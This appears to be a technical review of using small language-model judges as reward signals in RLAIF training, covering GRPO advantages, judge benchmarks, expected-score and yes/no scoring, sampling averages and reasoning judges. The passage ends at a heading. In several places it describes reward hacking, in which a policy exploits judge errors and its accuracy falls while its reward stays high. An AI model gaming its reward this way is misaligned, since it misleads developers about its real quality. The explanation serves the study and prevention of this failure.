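# Small language-model judges as reward signals in reinforcement learning from AI feedback: cost, accuracy and scoring without reasoning

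## How an AI judge supplies the reward in training

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one language model, the judge, rates the outputs of another, the policy, and the ratings serve as the reward for training the policy. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the developer trains the policy to produce the kind they prefer. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced some of them by having a model label which responses were less harmful, using about 16 written principles, while people still labelled which were more helpful (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024).

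A training run can need millions of ratings, so the judge's price and speed matter. Many developers therefore use a small judge, meaning one much cheaper to run than the best available models, often with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts).

### The training loop

Training normally starts from a model that already follows instructions, because the developer has first had it imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Each step of the loop then runs as follows:

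1. The policy receives a batch of prompts.
2. It writes one or more responses to each prompt, with some randomness, so that responses to the same prompt differ.
3. The judge reads each prompt and response, along with instructions about what counts as good, and returns a score.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

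The updated policy then generates new responses for the next step. Training uses only the judge's scores, with no reference answers, so the policy can learn any consistent error in the judge's scoring.

Most developers also add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The penalty guards against reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of improving. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, describes a possible mild case. Its trained policies often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to people.

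### Training a reward model, or asking the judge directly

AI feedback can enter the loop in two ways. In the older one, the judge does its work before reinforcement learning begins. The starting policy writes pairs of responses, the judge marks the better one in each pair, and the developer trains a separate reward model on those labels. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the training minimises

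$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead of the rejected one. During reinforcement learning the reward model supplies every score and the judge sits idle. Lee and colleagues point out that this makes even a very large judge affordable, since it labels each example only once.

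The reward model becomes outdated during training because it learned from the starting policy's responses, and the policy's new responses resemble those less and less. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, describes the same problem and suggests collecting new responses from the current policy, retraining the reward model on them with 10% of older data mixed in, and then continuing to train the policy. Lee and colleagues call this kind of repeated retraining time-consuming.

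Their alternative is direct RLAIF, which drops the reward model. The judge scores each response while training runs. In their version the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, and the reward is an average of the ten possible scores weighted by the judge's probability for each, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. An off-the-shelf judge never learned from the old policy's outputs, so it can't go stale in the same way. (It may still judge unfamiliar responses badly.)

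The judge now has to score responses during training, and the policy can't update until the scores arrive. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses to each. A judge scoring every response in such a run would produce 2,048 scores per step, or about two million in a thousand steps.

Engineers who measure this wait find it substantial. *SeekJudge* (2026), on agents that operate computers, attributes most of the overhead in its training runs to waiting for the reward model. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that systems often reserve a fixed share of their graphics processors for the judge, for example a quarter. It also reports that a processor reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge ran at only about 23% utilisation on average. Reasoning makes the wait longer because the judge generates a long stretch of text for each score instead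 of making a single pass, as *StageBreaker* (2026) describes in its work on training video generators.

### How scores become updates: GRPO

Many current runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

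where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. A positive value pushes the response's probability up and a negative one pushes it down.

Suppose the judge gives four responses to one prompt the scores 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy becomes more likely to produce the first response and less likely to produce the last, and the middle two have no direct effect.

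It does no harm here if a judge is equally harsh or generous to every response, because the advantages depend on the order of the responses to one prompt and the relative gaps between their scores. A judge that adds two points to every score gives 10, 8, 8 and 6, which produce exactly the same advantages.

If the judge instead returns 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9, the advantages are still +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a difference of a tenth of a point the same weight as a larger one, so if that tenth is noise, the policy trains on it as strongly as on a real difference in quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that groups with little variation get larger advantages.

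If a judge gives all four responses a 7, the policy learns nothing, because every score equals the mean. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often this happens with small judges and how many pairs of responses within a group tie. In its example of eight responses, six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. These scores still provide a training signal, but 15 of the 28 pairs tie, so the policy learns nothing about which of the six is best. A coarse scale can therefore limit a judge's usefulness as much as inaccurate scoring can.

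### Judging one response or comparing two

A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, while a pairwise judge reads two and picks the better one. Wang and colleagues observe that human annotators find it easier to rank two responses than to give absolute scores, and that rankings are a more reliable signal. This helps explain why so much preference data comes in pairs.

Pairwise judging is awkward to use with GRPO, which needs a number for every response. The simplest method is to compare every response with every other and turn the results into scores. With 16 responses, that takes 120 comparisons per prompt, against 16 calls for a pointwise judge. Judges also tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, and the usual correction is to ask twice with the order swapped, which brings the total to 240. Pointwise scoring therefore suits a small, fast judge better. *IRPM*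 (2026) lists pairwise schemes that need fewer comparisons, including a knockout tournament and comparing each response with a single reference response. Some developers still compare all pairs, as NVIDIA does in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) with a 235-billion-parameter judge that reasons about both responses before it scores and ranks them.

### What the judge benchmarks measure

Three public tests appear throughout the literature. All three measure agreement, which here means how often the judge picks the response that the test's makers marked as better.

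RewardBench (2024) has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Random guessing scores 50%. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. On most of them the judge must find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question asked) and ties. The ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good judge should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring any of the right ones. Models scored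 about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The highest score, 84.1%, came from a trained reward model with only 8 billion parameters, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in practice. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at choosing the best of 16 finished responses. In reinforcement learning runs with 17 reward models, those with very low scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Policies were significantly worse when the reward model and the policy descended from different models, even if the reward model was a top scorer. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

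*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can identify the correct response when both look plausible. The benchmark has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one not, so style offers little clue to which is correct. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. GPT-4o, asked simply for its preference, got 50.9%. A judge that flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders for only a quarter of the pairs, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing this result as no better than guessing. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 40.9%. The best result, 80.9%, came from o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, at its highest reasoning setting.

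### Lee and colleagues' experiments with direct RLAIF

The study that introduced direct RLAIF first appeared in September 2023, and its models are now several generations old. It is still worth knowing in detail because it measured both the judge and the trained policy.

Lee and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models in Extra-Small, Small and Large sizes. The policy was always Extra-Small. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. Human evaluators compared the results with those of the supervised fine-tuned baseline, which was the policy before reinforcement learning.

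With the Large model as judge and a separate reward model, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time. The figure for RLHF was 73%, a difference within the noise. Replacing the Large judge with the Extra-Small one lowered the figure to 68%, but removing the reward model and letting the Extra-Small judge score responses directly raised it to 74%. In a head-to-head comparison, people preferred the direct version to the otherwise identical one with a reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because it avoids the information lost in training a reward model, and because there is no reward model to become outdated as the policy changes.

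Some of these gains came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, which people tend to prefer. After a statistical correction for length, the 74% falls to 65% and the 60% to 56%. On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time, with the same model serving as both judge and starting policy.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to treat such win rates with care. Popular open models had first been trained to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained on feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The paper found that models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers matched or beat models trained with the full pipeline. A large gain from AI feedback may therefore only show that the baseline was weak. This objection has less force against the helpful-dialogue result, where there was no stronger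 model to imitate.

Lee and colleagues also measured how often each judge picked the same summary as a human annotator. The Large judge agreed 78.0% of the time, the Small judge 73.8% and the Extra-Small judge 62.7%. Human annotators agree with one another on this dataset 73–77% of the time. Position bias probably explains part of the drop, since the Extra-Small judge chose the same position after the summaries were swapped in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the Large judge.

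The judge trained a good policy even though it agreed with people only 62.7% of the time in pairwise comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. One likely reason is that, as a reward, the same model scored summaries one at a time, so it could not be biased by the order in which they were presented. Averaging over many thousands of scores probably helped too, since this tends to cancel random errors, though not consistent ones.

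Writing out reasoning before the verdict made little difference. These are the agreement rates for the Large judge, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | Brief instructions | Brief, reasoning first | Detailed instructions | Detailed, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.1% | 77.5% | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| Helpful replies | 67.8% | 69.1% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| Harmless replies | 69.4% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 70.1% |

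The largest gain was 1.4 points, and it nearly disappeared with detailed instructions. Sampling 16 lines of reasoning and averaging the verdicts made results worse by up to five points.

Small differences in agreement may still affect the policy. The team trained one policy on labels from the weakest summary prompt in the table (76.1%) and another on labels from the strongest (78.0%). People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length, although its reward model was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). Two policies are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a more accurate judge may not always provide a more useful reward.

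The finding on reasoning is the most dated. PaLM 2's reasoning averaged 61 tokens per summary pair, and nobody had used reinforcement learning to train those models to reason. Developers now train judges that way. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests judges of creative writing and finds that, at every size studied, those trained to reason agreed with a reference judge more often than those trained to answer immediately. Later sections cover the current evidence on reasoning and judge size, including whether better agreement produces a better policy.

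Anyone building a direct reward has to decide whether the judge should reason before scoring, how large it needs to be, and whether to ask it for one score or several. Lee and colleagues barely explored the last choice. Their detailed instructions defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, but asked for a single verdict and left the judge to weigh the four. Wang and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2024 rule-based rewards for safety, in which a model instead grades about 20 separate statements about each response, and a weighted sum turns the grades into a reward.

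## Getting a score from the judge without reasoning

The simplest way to get a reward from a judge is to ask for a score and use the number it prints. But judges print the same few numbers for most responses, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses with equal scores. A developer can get a much finer score from the same single pass through the model by using the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score.

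### From a digit to an expected score

Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually the most likely or a random draw. Reasoning-free scoring uses the probabilities at the position where the score belongs:

1. The prompt gives the judge the task, the response and a description of what counts as good, and asks for a single digit with no explanation.
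2. The software reads the probability of each score token.
3. Some probability usually falls on other tokens, such as a word that would open a sentence. Dividing each score's probability by the total for all the scores removes it.
4. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its renormalised probability:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s} s\,\frac{p(s)}{\sum_{t} p(t)}$$

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the scores 6, 7 and 8 for one response. The expected score is 0.6 + 3.5 + 3.2 = 7.3. For a second response, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the expected score is 6.7. The most likely score is 7 for both, so the two responses would tie on printed scores.

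For open models, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, start the judge's reply with a label such as "Rating A:", so that the next token is the score. This step can determine whether a judge works at all. With the label, Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for judging, picked the better response in 75.2% of RewardBench pairs. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, relied on the prompt alone to get a bare number from the same model and got no usable scores.

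Wang, Zhang and Choi assign the lowest score when they find no valid score token. In a training run, this rule would penalize the policy for the judge's formatting failures, so logging how often it applies would be useful.

The average has a theoretical argument behind it as well. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, consider a calibrated judge, meaning one whose expected score equals the average score that people would give to responses with those probabilities. If $Y$ is the human score, $m$ its average and $a$ any number the developer might report instead, then

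$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)^2] = \text{Var}(Y) + (m-a)^2.$$

The error is smallest when $a = m$, so for a calibrated judge the expected score has the lowest expected squared error of any single number. Real judges are often badly calibrated, so most of the evidence for using the expected score comes from experiments.

### How often printed scores tie

Girrbach and colleagues measured the problem with printed scores in 12 judges, from 7 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They had each judge write feedback and then a score for one preferred and one rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts, ten times per response with random sampling.

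Judges often gave different scores when they scored the same response repeatedly. For the most consistent judges, 70–80% of the scores matched the most frequent one, and for the least consistent, 40–50% did. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. As a result, the preferred and rejected responses tied in 23% to 48% of pairs on a 1–10 scale, depending on the judge, and in about 43% to 69% on a 1–5 scale.

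In GRPO, the bunching itself does little harm, but ties and random differences between samples are harmful. Using the expected score largely removes both. Exact ties are rare because the score takes real values, and the same input gives practically the same score each time because the score isn't drawn at random.

### Wang, Zhang and Choi's comparison

Wang, Zhang and Choi ran the fullest comparison of expected and printed scores. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. The pairs of responses came from RewardBench and from MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chatbot answers. From MT-Bench, they used 1,132 pairs on which every annotator agreed. The judges scored responses from 1 to 9, and a tie earned half a point.

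The experiments varied whether the judge scored one response at a time, scored two in one prompt or named the better of two. They also varied whether the judge wrote a short explanation first, and whether the final verdict came from the most likely token or from the average. The average was more accurate than the most likely token in 92 of 120 comparisons, counting each judge, format and data category separately.

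The table shows their RewardBench accuracy when the judges scored one response at a time, which is the format that suits GRPO.

| Judge | Most likely score, explanation first | Most likely score, no explanation | Expected score, explanation first | Expected score, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
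| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

For the small judges, the two changes work much better together. With Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the explanation alone adds 2.6 points and switching to the expected score alone adds 3.1, but doing both adds 9.7. GPT-4o gains only 2.9 points from doing both.

Nearly all the benefit of the expected score comes from breaking ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses without writing an explanation, its most likely score was the same for both responses in 35% of pairs. In those pairs, the expected score was higher for the better response 69% of the time, whereas a tie counts as 50%. This accounts for about 6.7 of the 7.1 points by which the expected score raised accuracy, from 72.2% to 79.3%. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

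The expected score is finer, but it can only reflect differences between responses that the judge already detects. On the maths and coding pairs in RewardBench, switching to the expected score raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.8% to 81.9%. On the hard chat pairs, many of which pair a polished wrong answer with a plainer correct one, accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 58.8%.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried a cautious version that lowers a response's score when the judge puts some probability on much worse scores. It subtracts the lower semi-deviation, a measure of spread that counts only the scores below the average:

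$$\sigma_- = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\bar{s} - s,\, 0)^2\big]}$$

The gain was small, from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o. It takes no extra compute, but the plain average provides almost all of the improvement.

### Why a written explanation can make the score worse

Judges that scored responses did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases when the verdict was the probability-weighted average score. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this to explanations narrowing the score distribution. Before the judge writes anything, its probabilities cover the various assessments it might give. Once it has written one, the score has to fit that text, so most of the probability moves to one number. The average is then close to the most likely score and adds little information.

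Their measurements fit this account. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of Llama-3.1-8B's score distribution was about 0.8 points on the 1–9 scale without an explanation and 0.5 with one. For GPT-4o, it was 0.8 without and 0.3 with. The wider spread helps here because it contained information about which response was better. Width alone isn't an advantage, since a judge with no information about the responses would have the widest distribution.

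The exception is small judges that name the better of two responses, which were less accurate without an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at this task fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench. Prometheus 2's fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, far below chance, although it reached 81.6% on the same pairs when it scored each response separately with no explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing is harder for a judge because it has to take in both responses at once, so the help from an explanation outweighs the information lost. Having the judge score both responses in one prompt recovered much of the lost accuracy, perhaps because the first score serves as an intermediate step. They advise having small judges score one response at a time, without reasoning, and using the average.

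Wang, Zhang and Choi tested only brief explanations, with one prompt per format and judges not trained to reason at length, so a current reasoning judge might do better. They also measured only agreement and did not train a policy.

### Asking for yes or no

When the judge has to decide whether a response meets a standard, such as correctness, the prompt can ask for "yes" or "no" instead of a digit. The score then comes from the log-odds, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

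Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this as a training reward for mathematics, which they call the continuous chain-of-thought reward. The judge reads the policy's whole solution and answers whether it is correct. The reward $r$ is

$$u = \frac{\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})}{\tau}, \qquad r = \begin{cases}\sigma(u) & \text{if } \sigma(u) \ge a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

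Here $\sigma$ maps the log-odds to the range from 0 to 1, $\tau$ controls how sharply the reward rises, and the cut-off $a$ sets low rewards to zero. With $\tau = 1$, $\sigma(u)$ is the probability of "yes" renormalised over "yes" and "no". If the judge gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the log-odds are about 1.1 and $\sigma(u)$ is 0.75. Raising $\tau$ to 2 lowers it to 0.63, closer to 0.5.

Shen and colleagues first tested the judge on 200 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem and counted how often the correct one received the higher reward. With Qwen3-8B as judge, the yes/no reward was right 88.0% of the time. A 1–10 score against a fixed rubric was right 74.5% of the time and took three times as long. The test counts ties as errors, which works against whole-number scores. Giving the judge a correct solution for reference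 and letting it reason before a 1–10 score raised accuracy to 86.5% but took seven times as long as the yes/no reward.

One of the policies they then trained was Galactica-125M, a very small model that solves problems by writing short Python programs, which the judge reads but never runs. It started at 21.8% on GSM8K's test problems. Trained only on the judge's yes/no reward, over about 385,000 questions without trusted answers, it reached 33.1%. Conventional training, in which a program checks the final answer, reached 30.5% with GSM8K's 7,356 labelled questions. The judge did better here because it could use far more data. On the same 385,000 questions, rewarding agreement with GPT-4's answers reached 36.0%. Rewarding agreement with the judge's own quick answers reached only 28.9%, so the judge, Qwen3-8B, was more useful for grading solutions than for supplying answers.

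The method also worked on competition mathematics. Training with only the yes/no reward from a 9-billion-parameter judge raised the score of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons at length, from 9.2% to 15.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Adding some training on checked answers raised the score to 16.7%.

In several runs that used only the judge's reward, accuracy fell sharply while the reward stayed high. Mixing in checked answers prevented this. A reward that ranks solutions accurately before training can therefore still fail once the policy is trained to maximize it.

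Converting the log-odds to a probability can leave GRPO with little difference in reward between responses. Girrbach and colleagues found that "yes" probabilities mostly sit close to 0 or 1. If three responses get 0.999, 0.99 and 0.01, the first two have almost the same reward, and the policy learns little about which is better. Their log-odds are 6.9, 4.6 and −4.6, so using log-odds as the reward separates the first two more clearly. A larger $\tau$ has a similar effect, and log-odds are also convenient for combining several criteria. The extra separation is only useful if the judge's confidence tracks quality that finely, which a developer can check on a sample of responses with known quality.

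### When the interface hides the probabilities

Some commercial interfaces return only the judge's text. A developer can then request several scores for the same response, with random sampling switched on, and average them. The average approaches the expected score, with a random error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

Sampling one score for each of the two responses, whose expected scores are 7.3 and 6.7, would put them in the right order 56% of the time, tie them 33% and reverse them 11%. Averaging eight samples for each would get the order right about 95% of the time.

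Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on RewardBench 2 without its ties domain, which leaves 1,753 prompts with four responses each. Their main judges were three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The judge scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and was counted as correct on a prompt only if the right response had the highest average score, with no tie. The models' built-in reasoning was off, but the prompt still asked for a new short explanation before the score in each sample.

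| Judge | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (large) | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (medium) | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano (small) | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Eight samples added 9.8 points for the large model, 14.4 for the medium and 19.1 for the small. Three samples gave about two-thirds of each gain.

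Averaging also made cheaper judges competitive with a single score from the large model. The interface charges for the prompt only once per request, so eight samples from the large model cost only 5 times as much as one. Averaging eight samples from the medium model cost 20% more than a single large-model score and was 7.5 points more accurate. Averaging eight from the small model roughly matched the single large-model score's accuracy at 40% of the cost.

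Much of the gain again came from breaking ties. For the large model, the share of prompts with a tie fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Because a tie always counted as wrong, accuracy would have risen somewhat even if the judge had broken ties at random. If these were all ties for first place, as the scoring rule implies, the rate of outright wrong choices rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. Averaging therefore resolved ties on about 16% of prompts, roughly 10 percentage points correctly and 6 incorrectly, whereas random tie-breaking would have resolved at most 8 correctly. This is a modest improvement in judgement, and breaking ties is also useful in itself for GRPO, as long as most are broken correctly.

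Averaging several scores from the judge can help even when the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, is zero. Lail and Markham found that scores still varied between calls at this setting, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware, and that averaging eight samples raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. The gain was about twice as large at temperature 1.

Averaging can't remove errors that all the samples share. If a judge overrates long answers, eight samples will overrate them too. Using several different judges helps less than one might hope, because their mistakes overlap. Liu and colleagues give the variance of the average error of $m$ judges as

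$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of each judge and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. They measured an average correlation of 0.78 among six small judges. By this formula, averaging all six would still leave about 81% of a single judge's error variance.

### A sentence of criteria, and attempts at escalation

The cheapest improvement Lail and Markham found was adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters for the type of task. For mathematics, they asked the judge whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate, and for safety, whether the response properly refused harmful requests. They finalized the sentences before collecting any data. With one sample, the large model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7% at almost no extra cost. Accuracy improved most on mathematics, by 12 points, and rose by 3.3 points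 on safety. It fell by about 2 points on precise instruction following, well within the noise.

The sentence still helped alongside averaging, raising the large model from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight samples. Samples for the same response varied as much as they did without the sentence, so it seems to have helped by separating good responses from bad ones. The study's best result was 85.8%, from using both techniques with Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83.4% with both.

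Showing the judge a previously scored example added 1–2 points with one sample and nothing reliable with eight.

Lail and Markham also tried escalation, in which the medium model scores everything and the large model steps in where the medium one seems unsure. They used the spread of the medium model's eight scores as the sign of uncertainty and tested three schemes:

- **Switching:** the large model's score replaces the medium model's when the spread exceeds a threshold. Partial escalation brought little benefit, and the useful settings were close to using one model for nearly everything.
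- **Blending:** the final score is a weighted average of the two models' scores, with more weight on the large model as the spread grows. It reached 80.2% on held-out prompts at 6.1 times the baseline cost, below the large model alone with eight samples (81.5% at 5 times).
- **Varying the number of samples:** the large model gives more samples to responses with a wider spread. With an average of at most two large-model samples per response, it reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Eight samples from the medium model alone got 79.2% at 1.2 times.

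The spread was a poor guide to errors. Given one correct and one incorrect judgement, it would identify the incorrect one about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The winner also depends on how four scores compare, so replacing one or two rarely changes it. GRPO compares responses within a group too, and mixing two judges there risks giving an undeserved advantage to the responses scored by the judge that tends to give higher scores.

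### Choosing the range of scores

A scale with more steps can reduce ties in the most likely score, but it does little for the accuracy of the expected score. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced their 1–9 scale with 1–99, ties in Llama-3.1-8B's most likely score fell from 35% of pairs to 24%, while GPT-4o's rose slightly. The accuracy of the expected score stayed at 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o.

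Liu and colleagues tested five scoring ranges (1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100) with small judges on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation, and found none that works best in general. Each range was the best for at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset. The expected score beat the most likely score in most runs.

They then chose the range for each of 24 combinations using one set of human-scored examples and tested it on another. The average rank correlation with human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement on order and 0 is none, was 0.187, compared with 0.149 for a fixed 1–5 scale and 0.181 for a fixed 1–10 scale. Choosing the best range in hindsight would have given 0.257, so the range matters a good deal, but a small labelled sample doesn't reliably identify the best one. The gain over a fixed 1–10 scale is too small to justify much effort.

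A scale that includes 10 can cause a technical problem. Girrbach and colleagues compared expected scores on a 0–10 scale with printed 1–10 scores that followed written feedback. Expected scores raised average accuracy across ten benchmarks from 74% to 80% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. They lowered it for all three Qwen judges, with Qwen3 32B falling from 75% to 57%.

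Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, but the cause is probably tokenization. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so the first token of "10" is "1", and software that reads only the next token would count a score of 10 as a 1. Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 avoid this problem because they treat "10" as one token. A scale from 1 to 9 is safe for both kinds of model.

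### Reading a score from the judge's internal states

When the output probabilities are unreliable, a developer with access to the model's internals can use its activations instead. These are lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and they represent what it has read so far. Girrbach and colleagues give the judge its usual prompt and record the activations at the position where the score would appear. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell good responses from bad ones using these activations, without changing the judge itself.

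The probe needs labelled examples. One set of labels came from an existing dataset of preferred and rejected responses. A cheaper set treated responses from strong models as good and responses from weak models as bad. Probes trained on the two sets were similarly accurate on pairs of responses. Results varied considerably from one training run to the next.

Their test closest to GRPO had judges score 22 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The table gives the rank correlation between each judge's scores and GPT-5 mini's ordering of the responses. The probes in the table were trained on the preference labels.

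| Judge | Printed 1–10 score | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 | not tested |

A probe adds almost nothing when the expected score already works, as it does for Phi-4. For Qwen3 14B, the probe recovers a good ranking, but the "yes" probability achieves most of the same improvement without training. Part of the probe's advantage may also come from training on examples from the same dataset as the test prompts. With the cheaper labels, the probe scored only 0.37 for Qwen3 14B and 0.33 for Phi-4, below the printed score in both cases.

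For most small judges, a probe is a fallback for when neither asking for a digit nor asking a yes/no question gives usable probabilities. Girrbach and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these scores, and they left the question of how well the scores resist reward hacking for future work.

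## Deciding whether the judge should reason first

Having the judge write out its reasoning before it scores makes some verdicts much more accurate and others slightly worse, depending mainly on what the judge assesses. When small judges compare pairs of answers to mathematics and coding problems, they score about 20 points higher if they reason at length than if they write little. They gain much less on safety and factual knowledge, and in one study of creative writing, reasoning made trained judges worse.

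Studies in this area use "reasoning" for both brief explanations, which are a few sentences that the prompt asks for, and extended reasoning, which is much longer. Models such as Qwen3 learned to write extended reasoning by training on problems with checkable answers, and the user can switch it on or off. Some of the apparent conflict between studies comes from not distinguishing between the two kinds.

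### What reasoning adds and what it can spoil

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. A judge that gives its verdict immediately has to do any checking in a single forward pass. If it reasons first, it can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. This should help most when the verdict depends on something the judge has to calculate.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from JudgeBench. The problem depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. That range has seven multiples of 7, and 49 contains 7 twice, so the answer is 8. One response missed the extra 7. Without extended reasoning, the judge preferred that response because its explanations were more detailed. With extended reasoning, the judge did the calculation itself and picked the correct response.

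Reasoning first should help in the same way when a prompt lists several requirements. If the prompt asks for exactly three paragraphs and forbids a certain word, a judge that reasons in writing can count the paragraphs and then look for the word, whereas a judge that scores immediately may rely on a general impression.

Reasoning can also bring in considerations that don't matter. Another of Zhang and colleagues' examples involved a question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The judge without extended reasoning chose the right response. The reasoning judge considered whether the test should focus on the dominant arm and whether the response had explained the choice of frequency. It then settled on the wrong option and marked down the better response for choosing a different one.

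That example shows a second danger, which is that the judge can commit to one line of argument. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that even a brief explanation narrows the score distribution. If the argument is wrong, the score therefore reflects little of the judge's initial uncertainty.

Reasoning often doesn't change the judge's verdict. For example, when the judge compared two explanations of why Mars looks red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide, it chose correctly both with and without reasoning.

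### The Qwen3 comparison

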